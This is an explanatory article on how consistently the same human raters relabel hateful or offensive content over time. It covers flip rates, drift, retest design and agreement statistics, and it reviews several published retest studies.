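# Consistency and drift when the same people relabel harmful content

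## What it means to label harm consistently

Labelling harm means deciding whether a piece of text, or the output of an AI system, is hateful, toxic, unsafe or otherwise harmful. The people who do this are called raters (research papers also use annotators, coders or labellers), and they do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose a rater finds this comment under a news story about housing: "They arrive, they get the flats, and we're not allowed to mention it." She marks it hateful in week one. In week three she sees the identical comment again and marks it acceptable, so it is unclear which label the dataset should record.

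An annotator might label a comment "hateful" and then answer differently when she sees it again two weeks later. The people who run the project could keep her first answer. They could prefer the second, since by then she had read several hundred more comments and may have known the task better. Or they could keep both, and treat the comment as one that the same careful person can label either way. Usually nobody shows her the comment again, so "hateful" goes into the dataset with no sign that she would have changed her answer.

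### What a harm label is

Many projects ask raters for a binary label, such as hateful or not, or safe or unsafe, while others ask for a grade. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four raters scored AI responses on a scale from completely unsafe to completely safe. Projects often convert grades into binary labels later. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had raters place difficult prompts to AI systems on a four-point scale (completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful, completely harmful), then merged the four points into safe and harmful before using the labels for training.

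Merging the ratings into "safe" and "harmful" affects how consistent a rater appears. A one-step move from "uncertain safe" to "uncertain harmful" shows up in the merged data as a complete reversal, while a one-step move from "uncertain harmful" to "completely harmful" doesn't show up. A rater's threshold is the level of severity above which she calls something harmful. For items close to it, like the comment about the flats, a slight change of mind is enough to change the label.

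Developers use labels like these to train content filters and the safety classifiers that screen what people type into language models (the systems behind chatbots). The data from Ferrao and colleagues was meant for training such classifiers. Similar labels are also used to test whether an AI system behaves safely. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three trained experts independently judged each AI response, and the majority label became the gold standard, the answer treated as correct in the evaluation.

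The wording of the question also matters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own view, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one view set down in the project's guidelines. Descriptive labels suit a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary, while a company that must enforce a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

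Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and its members agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time, no more often than the group giving personal opinions. Asking raters to set their own views aside seems to do little to raise agreement unless the guidelines are detailed enough to replace those views.

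Even detailed rules leave gaps, as Röttger and colleagues concede, and raters fill them with their own judgement. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten raters judged whether each item broke a safety rule they had been given. On deliberately borderline AI responses, individual raters matched the benchmark's own label, which a language model had produced, only 72.6% of the time. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets exist to train classifiers, so they need consistent labels and should ideally follow the prescriptive approach. But it also accepts that borderline cases are inevitable, noting that experts can disagree even over criminal law, which is highly prescriptive.

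If the project asked the rater whether she personally finds the comment about the flats hateful, she may have changed her mind, with both labels accurately reporting her view at the time. A descriptive dataset should keep both labels, with their dates. If the project asked whether the comment breaks a written rule, and the rule has not changed, one of her two labels is wrong. A prescriptive dataset should keep the label that fits the rule. If nobody can tell which label fits, the rule needs rewriting.

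### Agreement with oneself and agreement with others

Intra-rater agreement, also called self-agreement or stability, is how often one rater gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. Inter-rater agreement is how often two different raters give the same label to the same item, and papers on labelled data normally report this figure. Ferrao and colleagues had more than one person label 225 of their prompts. After the labels were merged into safe and harmful, these raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The team had picked prompts that a classifier found hard to call, so a middling figure is no surprise. It measures how far different people agreed, but it doesn't measure whether any one of them would have given the same labels a month later.

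A flip is a change in one rater's label for an identical item between two rounds. The flip rate is the share of relabelled items that flipped. The retest interval is the time between the first and second labelling of an item, which was two weeks for the flats.

Flips can affect a dataset differently depending on their direction. Suppose a rater labels 100 comments and calls 40 of them harmful. If she changes ten comments from harmful to acceptable in the second round and another ten from acceptable to harmful, her flip rate is 20% and she still calls 40 comments harmful. Flips like these, which go both ways about equally often and leave the overall rate of harmful labels unchanged, are random flips. If she instead changes 18 comments from harmful to acceptable and only two the other way, her flip rate is again 20%, but she now calls 24 comments harmful. This change in one direction over time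 is called drift. Her self-agreement is 80% in both cases, so no one could tell random flips from drift by that figure alone.

Random flips can come from attentive raters who have no settled view on whether a comment is harmful. "Random" describes the pattern of flips across many items, not the reason any one label changed.

### Why a stable rater can still be wrong

Communication researchers met these problems long before anyone trained a content filter, because they too rely on people to sort texts into categories. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) name three kinds of reliability, which are stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Krippendorff explains them in a later guide to text analysis software.

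In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff defines stability as whether one person can repeat the work over time and get the same result. Reproducibility, which he also calls replicability, is whether different people working independently from the same instructions produce the same labels. Accuracy is how well the labels match a standard that people already trust.

Krippendorff treats stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest, although Hayes and Krippendorff had earlier described reproducibility as arguably the strongest kind and the most feasible to test. The rankings differ mostly for a practical reason. Checking accuracy requires a trusted standard, which seldom exists, and a project that had one for every item would have no reason to pay raters. Reproducibility is therefore generally the best that a project can check.

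Stability ranks low because a rater can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a rater marks a comment as hateful whenever it contains a swear word and never otherwise. If she sees the same thousand comments next month, she will repeat every label, so her flip rate will be zero. But each time she will pass the comment about the flats and every other politely worded attack, and flag people who are swearing at their football team, which is wrong by any sensible definition of hate speech.

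Adding more raters does not necessarily expose the mistake. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn that raters may agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way or following the same unclear instruction. For example, raters who all looked for swear words would have high self-agreement and high inter-rater agreement.

A label given under prescriptive instructions is wrong if it departs from the guidelines, at least where they are clear. Descriptive instructions ask for the rater's own opinion, so a stable rater is wrong only if she misreads the comment or misreports what she thinks. Such errors are hard for anyone else to detect. Röttger and colleagues note that when descriptive raters disagree, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether they hold different beliefs or one of them made a mistake.

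So stable labels are not necessarily accurate, but instability limits how accurate they can be. Suppose a fixed rule gives each comment one correct label, harmful or acceptable. Whenever a rater flips a label between rounds, exactly one of her two labels for that comment is wrong. If she flips on 20% of comments, at least 10% of her labels over the two rounds are wrong, even if she labeled every other comment correctly both times. In general, the error rate across the two rounds is at least half the flip rate. It can be far higher, as it is for the rater who looks for swear words.

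Instability also lowers agreement between people, because two raters with identical opinions will give different labels to some comments if each labels inconsistently. Krippendorff says that measures of reproducibility pick up both inconsistency within each person and disagreement between people. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, likewise holds that low self-agreement harms both reproducibility and accuracy. A project that reports only inter-rater agreement therefore cannot separate inconsistency from disagreement unless it has at least some raters label the same comments again.

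### How rarely anyone checks

Few projects have the same people label the same items more than once and report how well the labels match. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues looked for such projects in the ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics' online archive, which holds much of the published research on how computers process human language. Their September 2022 search returned 138 publications. After they removed duplicates and unsuitable papers, 56 full papers remained, about 0.07% of the more than 80,000 in the archive.

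The percentage slightly overstates the neglect. Many papers in the archive involve no human labelling, as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge, and this kind of search can miss researchers who repeated labels but described it in other words. It also does not cover the many recent safety datasets for language models. Still, the true count would have to be many times higher for self-agreement to look like a routine check.

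The 56 papers have little to do with harm. More than half concern machine translation, mostly people's judgements of translation quality. Only one deals with abusive language. It studies abuse aimed at conversational AI systems, and its three authors all later worked on the review. Researchers who gave a reason for collecting repeat labels usually mentioned quality control or rater consistency. None of them considered that a rater's inconsistency might itself be informative, for example as a sign that an item is ambiguous.

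The timing of the repeat labels is another weakness. In 15 of the 56 papers, Abercrombie and colleagues could not work out how long raters had waited before labelling the same item again. In most of the others, the repeat came within the same session. A rater who sees a comment again after twenty minutes may just remember her first answer, in which case the repeat tests memory more than judgement. When Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own retest with a two-week gap, roughly one answer in four changed.

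Interviews by Harvey and colleagues suggest that measuring intra-rater agreement is still rare. In November and December 2025, they held hour-long interviews with ten researchers in North America, all of whom had labelled data and nine of whom had also managed labelling projects. Seven of the ten calculated inter-rater agreement, and eight checked a sample of labels by hand. Very few had measured intra-rater agreement, also called test-retest reliability, and some appeared not to know of it. "Like, check over your own work?" one of them asked. "I don't know that that's ever been done."

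Two of the ten people Harvey and colleagues recruited saw particular value in the practice. One called it "low-hanging fruit" for judging a rater's quality. The other thought it especially important for subjective tasks, because a person's understanding of the concept changes as they work, which might be how drift begins. The group was small and recruited for variety of experience, so it cannot establish how common the practice is. Its members worked in education, law and general machine learning, and commercial content moderation may well be different.

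Researchers have understandable reasons for leaving the check out. Several interviewees felt they needed high inter-rater agreement for outsiders to accept their labels as valid, even though they knew agreement is not the same as correctness. Repeat labelling takes time and money, as Amidei points out, and the longer hours can make raters tired or careless, adding to the inconsistency the test is supposed to measure. There is also no agreed procedure to follow. Among the papers in the Anthology that waited beyond a single session, the gap between the two labels ranged from a few minutes to a year.

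## How flips and drift are measured

To measure flips, a project has the same raters label the same items twice, with a wait in between. The calculation is simple, and most problems with a retest come from which items are chosen, how long the wait is and which raters return.

### Setting up a retest

Relabelling a random sample of items gives a flip rate for the whole dataset. Planning the repeats from the start can give something close to this. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) describes a project in which 83 native speakers labelled over 1.6 million Twitter posts in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the posts were labelled twice, either by the same person or by two different people. The repeats were a good way to spot poor raters. Two people had labelled over 90% of the German posts, and their self-agreement was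 0.59 and 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that, like kappa, has a maximum of 1.

Other teams repeat the items they expect to be difficult. Abercrombie and colleagues picked 50 items for each of four tasks because the original raters had disagreed about them. One answer in four changed, but the rate would probably be lower for ordinary comments. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored texts they had disagreed on, along with a control set on which their scores had been less than three points apart. The further apart their original scores were, the more each rater's score moved. Even the control scores moved, mostly by up to 25 points, on a scale where a gap of more than 50 points counted as high disagreement.

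Part of that pattern is a statistical effect. When two scores are far apart, at least one of them is probably extreme, and a second score tends to be less extreme even if the rater's opinion hasn't changed. With binary labels, a careless choice of items to repeat can create the appearance of drift. If a project double-checks only the items a rater labeled harmful, she can only flip from harmful to acceptable, so any flips will make her seem more lenient, whether or not her standards have changed. To measure drift, a project has to repeat items with both labels, in known proportions.

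The rater should not see her first answer. Survey researchers sometimes show people their earlier answers, a practice called dependent interviewing, because it helps with factual questions such as where someone works. But people may just accept the old answer, and *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites evidence that they then report too little change. The instructions also need to stay the same. If the project rewrites its definition of hate speech between rounds, nobody can tell whether a flip came from the rater or the new wording.

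The items should come back in a different order, so that the rater can't use the sequence to recall her earlier labels. Medical researchers often have specialists read the same image twice, and many vary how the images are presented. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory of an earlier reading could have affected a later one, and in 43 of them the researchers had put the images in random or nearly random order. In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, the pathologist who read the same tissue images in three sessions also saw them at a different angle each time. When raters compare two AI responses, researchers can swap the responses' positions, as they did for each repeated pair in a retest reported in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*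 (2026).

That retest also included pairs in which the two responses were identical, to catch anyone who was not reading. Another attention check uses items the team has already labelled. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers score words and phrases from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers labelled 5% of the terms themselves and discarded all the work of anyone whose accuracy on those terms fell below 70%. These checks test attention, and a rater can pass them without having a settled view of a hard case. If a team also dropped people for changing their answers, it would remove the changes it set out to measure.

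Some raters won't return for the second round. Of the 30 people who began the first task for Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks, and the published figures are based on those 16. People who come back two weeks later may be more careful than people who don't, in which case the measured flip rate is too low. A team can partly check this by comparing the first-round labels of people who stayed and people who left.

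A flip rate is more precise when more items are relabeled. If one rater flips on 20% of 200 randomly chosen items, the true rate for the whole dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 26%. With 50 items, the range is about 9% to 31%. Adding raters who label the same 50 items narrows the range less than one might expect, because a confusing comment is likely to confuse several of them. For this reason, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), which compares raters' labels from before and after a long annotation job, estimates uncertainty by redrawing the set of texts at random 10,000 times, keeping all the labels for each text together.

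### How long to wait

Two studies have compared different retest intervals directly, and neither concerned harm. *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010) tested annotators who were matching words in Chinese sentences to words in their English translations. Self-agreement was measured with the F-score, which combines the share of links in each version that also appear in the other. It fell from 98.15% after one week to 97.07% after two weeks and 94.51% after a month, so the mismatch roughly tripled, from under 2% to over 5%. But the paper gives few details of the retest. Its tests of agreement between annotators used four news files of 185 to 431 Chinese characters each, and if the retest was that small, the whole decline could amount to a few dozen links or fewer.

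Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested shorter intervals by having workers score 180 terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. In 37% of cases, the same worker gave the same term a different score the second time, and those scores changed by 1.27 points on average. Changes became more common as the time between ratings increased.

Both results could mean that people's judgements shift with time, or that people repeat answers they remember when the wait is short. Such memory would lower the measured flip rate. For example, if a rater would flip on 20% of items when judging them all afresh, but remembers and repeats her first label for 30% of them, she can flip only on the other 70%, and the retest will show a flip rate of 14%.

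Survey researchers have measured how well people remember their earlier answers. Rettig and Struminskaya describe a 1990 Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris, in which about 70% of people could repeat an answer correctly after nine minutes and about 40% could after two weeks. Not all of them were remembering, since someone who still holds the same opinion or guesses well will also get it right. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) estimated the effect of memory by first asking people whether they remembered their answer. They used the success rate among those who said no as a baseline, and attributed any additional success among those who said yes to memory. After about 20 minutes, 60% of people reproduced their earlier answer, and Schwarz and colleagues estimated that 17% did so because of memory.

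Unlike raters in a retest, people in these studies were trying to reproduce their old answers, so the figures measure how much they could remember, not how much those memories would have changed a fresh judgement. Labelling work may also be unusually easy to forget. Van Meurs and Saris found that memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes when the questions in between were on a similar subject, but lasted about 80 minutes when they were on other subjects. A rater who has read 300 more comments about immigration may therefore remember little of the one about the flats. However, when Schwarz and colleagues tried to disrupt people's memory with a one-minute grammar task, it made no difference.

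The effect of memory also depends on which answers people remember. Rettig and Struminskaya asked members of a German survey panel to recall answers they had given four months earlier on an 11-point scale. Some could, though far fewer than in studies with short gaps, and they recalled answers at the ends of the scale better. If the same holds for harm, a rater will mostly remember the outright threats, which she would have marked harmful again anyway, and forget the borderline comments. Memory would then hide fewer flips than the simple calculation suggests.

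Two weeks is a common gap between labeling rounds. Abercrombie and colleagues chose it based on the two studies above, and it was the median gap in the radiology experiments that Haygood and colleagues reviewed. The pathology study waited more than 14 days, as guidelines from the College of American Pathologists recommend. Retests of hate speech labels have used gaps of two to eight weeks. The evidence that two weeks is enough is mixed. Schwarz and colleagues cite a study of health questionnaires in which reliability did not differ between gaps of two days and two weeks. But the Dutch figure of 40% suggests that some memory remains, and Haygood and colleagues cite work on medical images in which all conscious memory took 50 days to fade.

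The drawback of a longer wait is that it gives people time to change their minds. For researchers who only want to measure how noisy their labels are, real changes of opinion are a nuisance, and a gap of two weeks to a month is a reasonable compromise. Researchers looking for drift need to detect those changes. They could randomly assign items to different intervals, so that each rater sees some again after two weeks and others after two months. As raters forget their first labels, flips should become more common in both directions, whereas drift adds them mainly in one.

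### A simple model of a flip

How severe a comment seems to a rater can change between readings, depending on what she read just before or whether she hears the last few words as a complaint or a sneer. Suppose she labels it harmful whenever it seems severe enough to exceed her threshold, which happens with probability *p* on each reading. If she labels it twice and the readings are independent, the chance that she says harmful and then acceptable is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance of a flip is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*).

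For a comment at her threshold, *p* is 0.5 and she flips half the time. At *p* = 0.85 she flips 25.5% of the time, and at *p* = 0.95 she flips 9.5% of the time. If felt severity follows a bell curve, these two comments lie about 1 and 1.6 standard deviations above her threshold. The formula is symmetrical, so she flips as often on a comment she calls harmful 15% of the time as on one she calls harmful 85% of the time.

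The same overall flip rate can come from very different sets of items. If an annotator's flip rate is 20%, she could be equally likely to choose either label on four comments in ten and label the rest consistently. She could also waver slightly on every comment, giving each its less usual label about 11% of the time. In the first case the project should find the ambiguous comments and deal with them, but in the second there are no particular comments to find. Two rounds of labels look the same in both cases, so the project would need several more rounds to tell them apart.

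The model also covers drift. If a rater's threshold rises between rounds, *p* falls for every comment, from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The chance that she changes a label from harmful to acceptable is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), and the chance that she changes it the other way is *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). The difference is *p*₁ − *p*₂, the drop in her rate of harmful labels. For example, if *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 for a comment, she goes from harmful to acceptable 35% of the time and from acceptable to harmful 15% of the time. Her total flip rate is 50%, the same as if her threshold had not moved.

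### Telling drift from random flips

A project has to count the flips in each direction separately to find drift. For example, a rater might label 200 comments twice and flip on 40 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful in both rounds | 50 | 60 |
| Harmful, then acceptable | 30 | 20 |
| Acceptable, then harmful | 10 | 20 |
| Acceptable in both rounds | 110 | 100 |
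| Total harmful, round one | 80 | 80 |
| Total harmful, round two | 60 | 80 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| McNemar statistic | 10 | 0 |

Case A shows drift and Case B shows only random flips, but kappa is nearly the same for both. In Case A, she called 40% of comments harmful in round one and 30% in round two. If the two rounds were unrelated, both labels would be harmful for 12% of comments (0.4 × 0.3) and both acceptable for 42% (0.6 × 0.7), so the expected agreement is 54%. Her actual agreement was 80%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that she achieved, which is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.57. For Case B, the expected agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.58.

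Krippendorff's alpha is slightly better than Cohen's kappa at detecting drift. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that kappa uses separate label rates for each annotator, which in a retest means separate rates for each round. Alpha pools them, so a change in the rate lowers the score. But alpha is 0.56 for Case A and 0.58 for Case B, a difference too small to reveal drift.

McNemar's test uses only the comments whose labels flipped. Its statistic is the squared difference between the numbers of flips in each direction, divided by the total number of flips. This is (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10 in Case A and 0 in Case B. If flips were equally likely to go either way, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of retests, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would occur in about 2 of every 1,000.

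The statistic grows with the number of comments, so a large retest can produce a high value for a trivial drift. It helps to report the change in the harmful rate as well, which for Case A is a fall from 40% to 30%. In a small retest, a low value is weak evidence that a rater has held steady. For example, ten flips split eight to two give 3.6, which is just under the usual cutoff. The test should also be run separately for each rater, because if one has become more lenient and another stricter by the same amount, pooling their labels gives a statistic near zero.

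With more than two labels, changes can follow a pattern without moving up or down. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels for its function in the story, then do it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The two readings went through much the same functions but started them one step apart. In a flip rate, this would count as plain inconsistency, though the expert's sense of the story had mostly held. The study used a single reader and a task far from content moderation, but a rater choosing between "insult", "threat" and "hate" could shift a boundary in a similarly orderly way.

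### When harm is rare

In many datasets most items are harmless, so raw agreement greatly overstates how consistently raters identify the harmful ones. Suppose a rater marks 10 of 200 comments as harmful in each round, but only five of them are the same. She has flipped on ten comments, so her raw agreement is 95%. But she reversed half of her original harmful labels, so the harmful examples used to train a filter would depend on which round the project kept.

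Almost all of that 95% comes from comments that nobody would have marked. If she had picked ten comments at random each time, the expected agreement would have been 90.5%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and comes to 0.47. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) similarly warns, about its own figures for agreement between annotators, that it is easier to agree that a label is absent when labels are rare.

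That study uses a different correction for chance, Gwet's AC1, which greatly changes the result here. For the rater with ten harmful labels in each round, AC1 is 0.94. Its estimate of chance agreement stays low when one label dominates, so the many comments she didn't mark as harmful in either round raise her score a lot. That might suit a project where the main aim is to avoid flagging harmless comments, but 0.94 is badly misleading for one that needs to catch harmful ones.

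A simpler measure is the share of first-round harmful labels that the rater repeats, which is 50% here. This is based on only ten comments, so the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A study can estimate it more precisely by including extra comments that raters first marked harmful, along with enough of the others, and then weighting the results to match the proportions in the full dataset.

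Raw agreement can also be much higher than kappa when items are contested. For offensive language, Abercrombie and colleagues report mean self-agreement of 74.4% and a mean kappa of 0.27. They averaged kappa over items, whereas the values of 0.57 and 0.47 in the worked examples here are each for one rater across many comments, so 0.27 isn't directly comparable to them.

### Graded scales

If raters use a scale, a flip rate ignores the size of each change. On a four-point scale like Ferrao and colleagues', a shift of one step counts the same as a jump from one end to the other. Weighted kappa gives larger changes more weight. In its simplest form, a one-step change on this scale gets a third of the weight of a change across the whole scale. Another version squares the distances, which reduces that to a ninth. Mozetič and colleagues used a version of alpha that works on the same principle,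 so a change from negative to positive counted for more than a change from negative to neutral. When raters can tick several categories at once, alpha can measure how far two sets of ticks overlap, as it does in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*.

Mean absolute change is easier to interpret because it is the average number of points by which a score moved. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports values between 0.21 and 0.33 on a five-point scale, depending on the question, and treats this as high stability. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's retest, it works out to about 0.47 points on a nine-point scale, counting unchanged scores as zero. Small averages can still matter if the project later merges the scale into two labels, since an average change of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the items moved by one point.

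Averages of absolute change also don't show direction. If a rater scores every comment exactly one point lower in the second round, her mean absolute change is 1, the same as if half the comments had gone up a point and half had gone down. Her signed average is −1, which shows the drift. The correlation between her two rounds would be perfect, so it wouldn't show the drift at all. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items. A uniform shift like hers lowers one version of it but doesn't affect another. If a paper doesn't say which version it used, readers can't tell whether drift would have lowered the reported value.

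Two rounds of scores can correlate highly and still differ in ways that matter in practice. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored how much each section of a research article contributed, and scored 50 articles twice. Their two rankings of the sections had a mean correlation of 0.89, but the top-scoring section changed for 26% of the articles.

### Checking consistency without a retest

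Retests are slow and people drop out of them, so Amidei proposes a check for comparisons that needs only one session. Suppose a rater says that comment A is more hateful than B, and B more hateful than C. If she then says that C is more hateful than A, her answers can't all fit on one scale. Answers that do fit are called transitive, and the check counts how many sets of three comments she orders transitively.

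A rater's answers can be transitive by luck. If ties are allowed, 13 of the 27 possible sets of answers to the three comparisons are transitive, so a rater answering at random would pass 48% of the time. Amidei corrects for this with the same formula as kappa, which gives a rater who passes on 90 sets out of 100 a score of 0.81. Without ties, six of the eight possible sets of answers are transitive, so the chance rate rises to 75% and the same 90 passes score only 0.60. For this reason, Amidei considers the check unsuitable for comparisons without ties.

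The method requires comparisons between comments, so it can't be used on ordinary harmful-or-acceptable labels, which are given to one comment at a time. It also assumes that the rater applies one fixed criterion throughout, and Amidei warns that it works less well when the criterion is vague. This is a serious problem when the criterion is harm. A rater might rank A above B because A contains a slur, B above C because B is a threat, and C above A because C targets a child. She would fail the check even though each answer is defensible. Amidei presents the theory and leaves testing on real annotators to future work.

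Transitivity checks can also fail to detect drift. A rater whose threshold for harm has risen can still rank every comment as she did before, so she would pass every check while calling fewer and fewer comments harmful. Only labels from two different times would show the change.

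## How often judgments of harm flip

Crowd workers who relabel hateful or offensive comments after two weeks change about 25% of their labels. Researchers and trained raters change about 2% to 14%. These figures come from five small retests that used different comments as well as different people, so the gap has several possible causes.

### Crowd workers after two weeks or more

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) used Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to recruit 30 native German speakers who were also fluent in English. Each person labelled 96 comments as hateful or not, half in English and half in German. The comments came from an existing dataset that experts had translated so as to keep the level of abuse the same, and many dealt with subjects like Black Lives Matter and the Israeli–Palestinian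 conflict. Earlier annotators had labelled about 41% of the comments hateful.

The raters got a short definition of hateful language, one example of each kind and little other guidance, because the researchers wanted the raters' own views. Every page of five comments repeated the definition and examples, so raters didn't have to remember them. The raters did the second round two to eight weeks after the first. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, 22 passed all the attention checks, which were clear-cut examples of hate.

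The 22 people who hadn't failed a check gave the same label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49), so their flip rate was 25.5%. Including the six who had failed one gave similar results, so inattention bad enough to fail a check doesn't explain the flip rate.

The most consistent rater repeated 91.6% of her labels, and the least consistent repeated only 20.0%. Random guessing would repeat about half, so it can't explain the 20%. Swapping the two answers in one round could, but then she would have failed that round's attention checks. A large change in her threshold is more plausible. If she called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the worst comments hateful in the other, she would pass every check and still reverse most of her labels. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report the direction of the flips, but anyone could check it against the public labels. The other 21 raters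 repeated 77.1% of their labels on average.

Some people are much more consistent than others at this task. With 96 comments each, chance alone would give the raters' scores a standard deviation of about four points. The actual figure was 15.7 points for all 22 raters and about ten without the outlier.

People who came back later than two weeks were no less consistent than those who came back promptly. Abercrombie and colleagues see this as further support for a two-week gap, but note that they had few data points. Each rater returned only once, so the comparison is between different people, and people varied a lot. If half had returned early and half late, a difference of less than about 13 points between the halves would have been hard to distinguish from chance, so a moderate decline between week two and week eight could easily have gone unnoticed.

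### Changing the language

In the second round, half of the comments reappeared in the same language and half in the other one. Raters repeated 72.3% of their labels when the language stayed the same and 76.9% when it changed. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected more flips when the language changed, because bilingual people tend to find swear words weaker in their second language and sometimes judge moral dilemmas differently in it. Only eight of the 22 raters were more consistent when the language stayed the same. The direction of the change made little difference, with 77.2% of labels repeated from English to German and 76.6% from German to English.

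Translation probably doesn't make people more consistent. Each rater saw different comments in the two conditions, and the researchers treated the change of language as a property of the comment, which suggests that the same comments changed language for every rater. If those comments happened to be slightly easier to judge, that could account for the whole difference in consistency. The researchers suspect that 96 comments were too few to separate the effect of language from other factors.

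They also tried to predict which comments would be stable, using features such as length, insults, political terms and the original label. Words that name a group, such as "feminists", had the largest effect, with self-agreement about seven points higher on comments containing them, other things being equal. Insults added about three points, and comments that earlier annotators had called hateful were no more or less stable than the rest. None of the features was a strong predictor. They had so few comments that they could have missed a real pattern, but the result doesn't support the idea that a project can find its unstable labels by searching for certain words.

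### Offence compared with other tasks

In their 2025 retest, Abercrombie and colleagues got a figure for offensive language close to the 2023 average. Sixteen American crowd workers relabelled 50 items after two weeks and repeated 74.4% of their labels. The two results are close partly by luck. The 2023 average could be off by about seven points because the raters differed so much, and the 2025 figure could be off by about four because of differences between the items.

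The same 16 people also relabelled 50 items for each of three other tasks:

| Task | Possible labels | Same label both times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | Offensive, not offensive | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | Positive, negative, objective | 69.2% |
| Entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) | Follows, contradicts, neutral | 72.6% |
| Anaphora (whether an expression such as "it" refers to something) | Refers, does not refer | 80.5% |

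Raters were slightly more consistent about offence than about entailment, even though people often assume that judgements about offence are more subjective than judgements about grammar or logic. The only statistically reliable difference in self-agreement was between sentiment and anaphora.

The ranking also depends on how chance agreement is estimated. Raters guessing evenly among the options would repeat half their labels with two options but only a third with three. If consistency is measured as a share of the possible improvement over such guessing, offence comes last at 0.49, against 0.54 for sentiment, 0.59 for entailment and 0.61 for anaphora. On the kappas that Abercrombie and colleagues report, which use a different estimate of chance, offence is almost level with entailment at the top. So the study doesn't show that judgments of harm are unusually stable or unstable.

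Individual raters in the 2025 study repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels across the four tasks. That is not much more variation than chance would produce. In the hate speech retest, by contrast, some people were far less consistent than others. The 2025 study accepted only people with a perfect approval record on Prolific, and its least careful raters may have been among the 14 who dropped out.

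### Researchers and trained raters

In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and three co-authors relabelled 100 texts at least a week after first labelling them. The texts were a random sample from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which more than half of the texts are offensive. Two of the five gave each text a single label (offensive, normal or undecided) and repeated 91% of their labels on average.

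The other three authors gave each text three labels. For the strict label, they marked a text offensive if it contained any offensive word. For the relaxed label, they relied more on their own values and could mark a text offensive even if it contained no such word. For the third, they considered whether the text would still be offensive if a member of the group it mentions had written it. Their average consistency was 86% for the strict label and 89% for each of the other two.

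Raters repeated the strict label least consistently, although it should be the easiest to repeat because it only requires spotting words. The reason may be that the guidelines told each rater to use a mental list of offensive words, which can change in a week. But the groups are too small to show which scheme is better. One of the three authors repeated 99% of the strict labels, so the other two averaged only about 80%. Arhin and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from the comparison.

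*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) reports higher self-agreement among students who labelled abuse aimed at three chatbots. Eight undergraduates in gender studies and sociology rated each message on a five-point scale, from friendly to strongly abusive, and later relabelled 10% of the data. Their kappa was 0.89 for whether a message was abusive, but lower for finer judgements, at 0.79 for severity and 0.72 for whether the abuse was explicit or implicit.

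The appendix that describes this retest gives neither the raw agreement nor the time between rounds, but one can estimate the agreement. About 20% of the labels in the full dataset were "abusive". If the relabelled messages had the same mix, two unrelated sets of labels would match 68% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.89 would then mean raw agreement of about 96%, so the students would have changed their labels on about 4% of messages.

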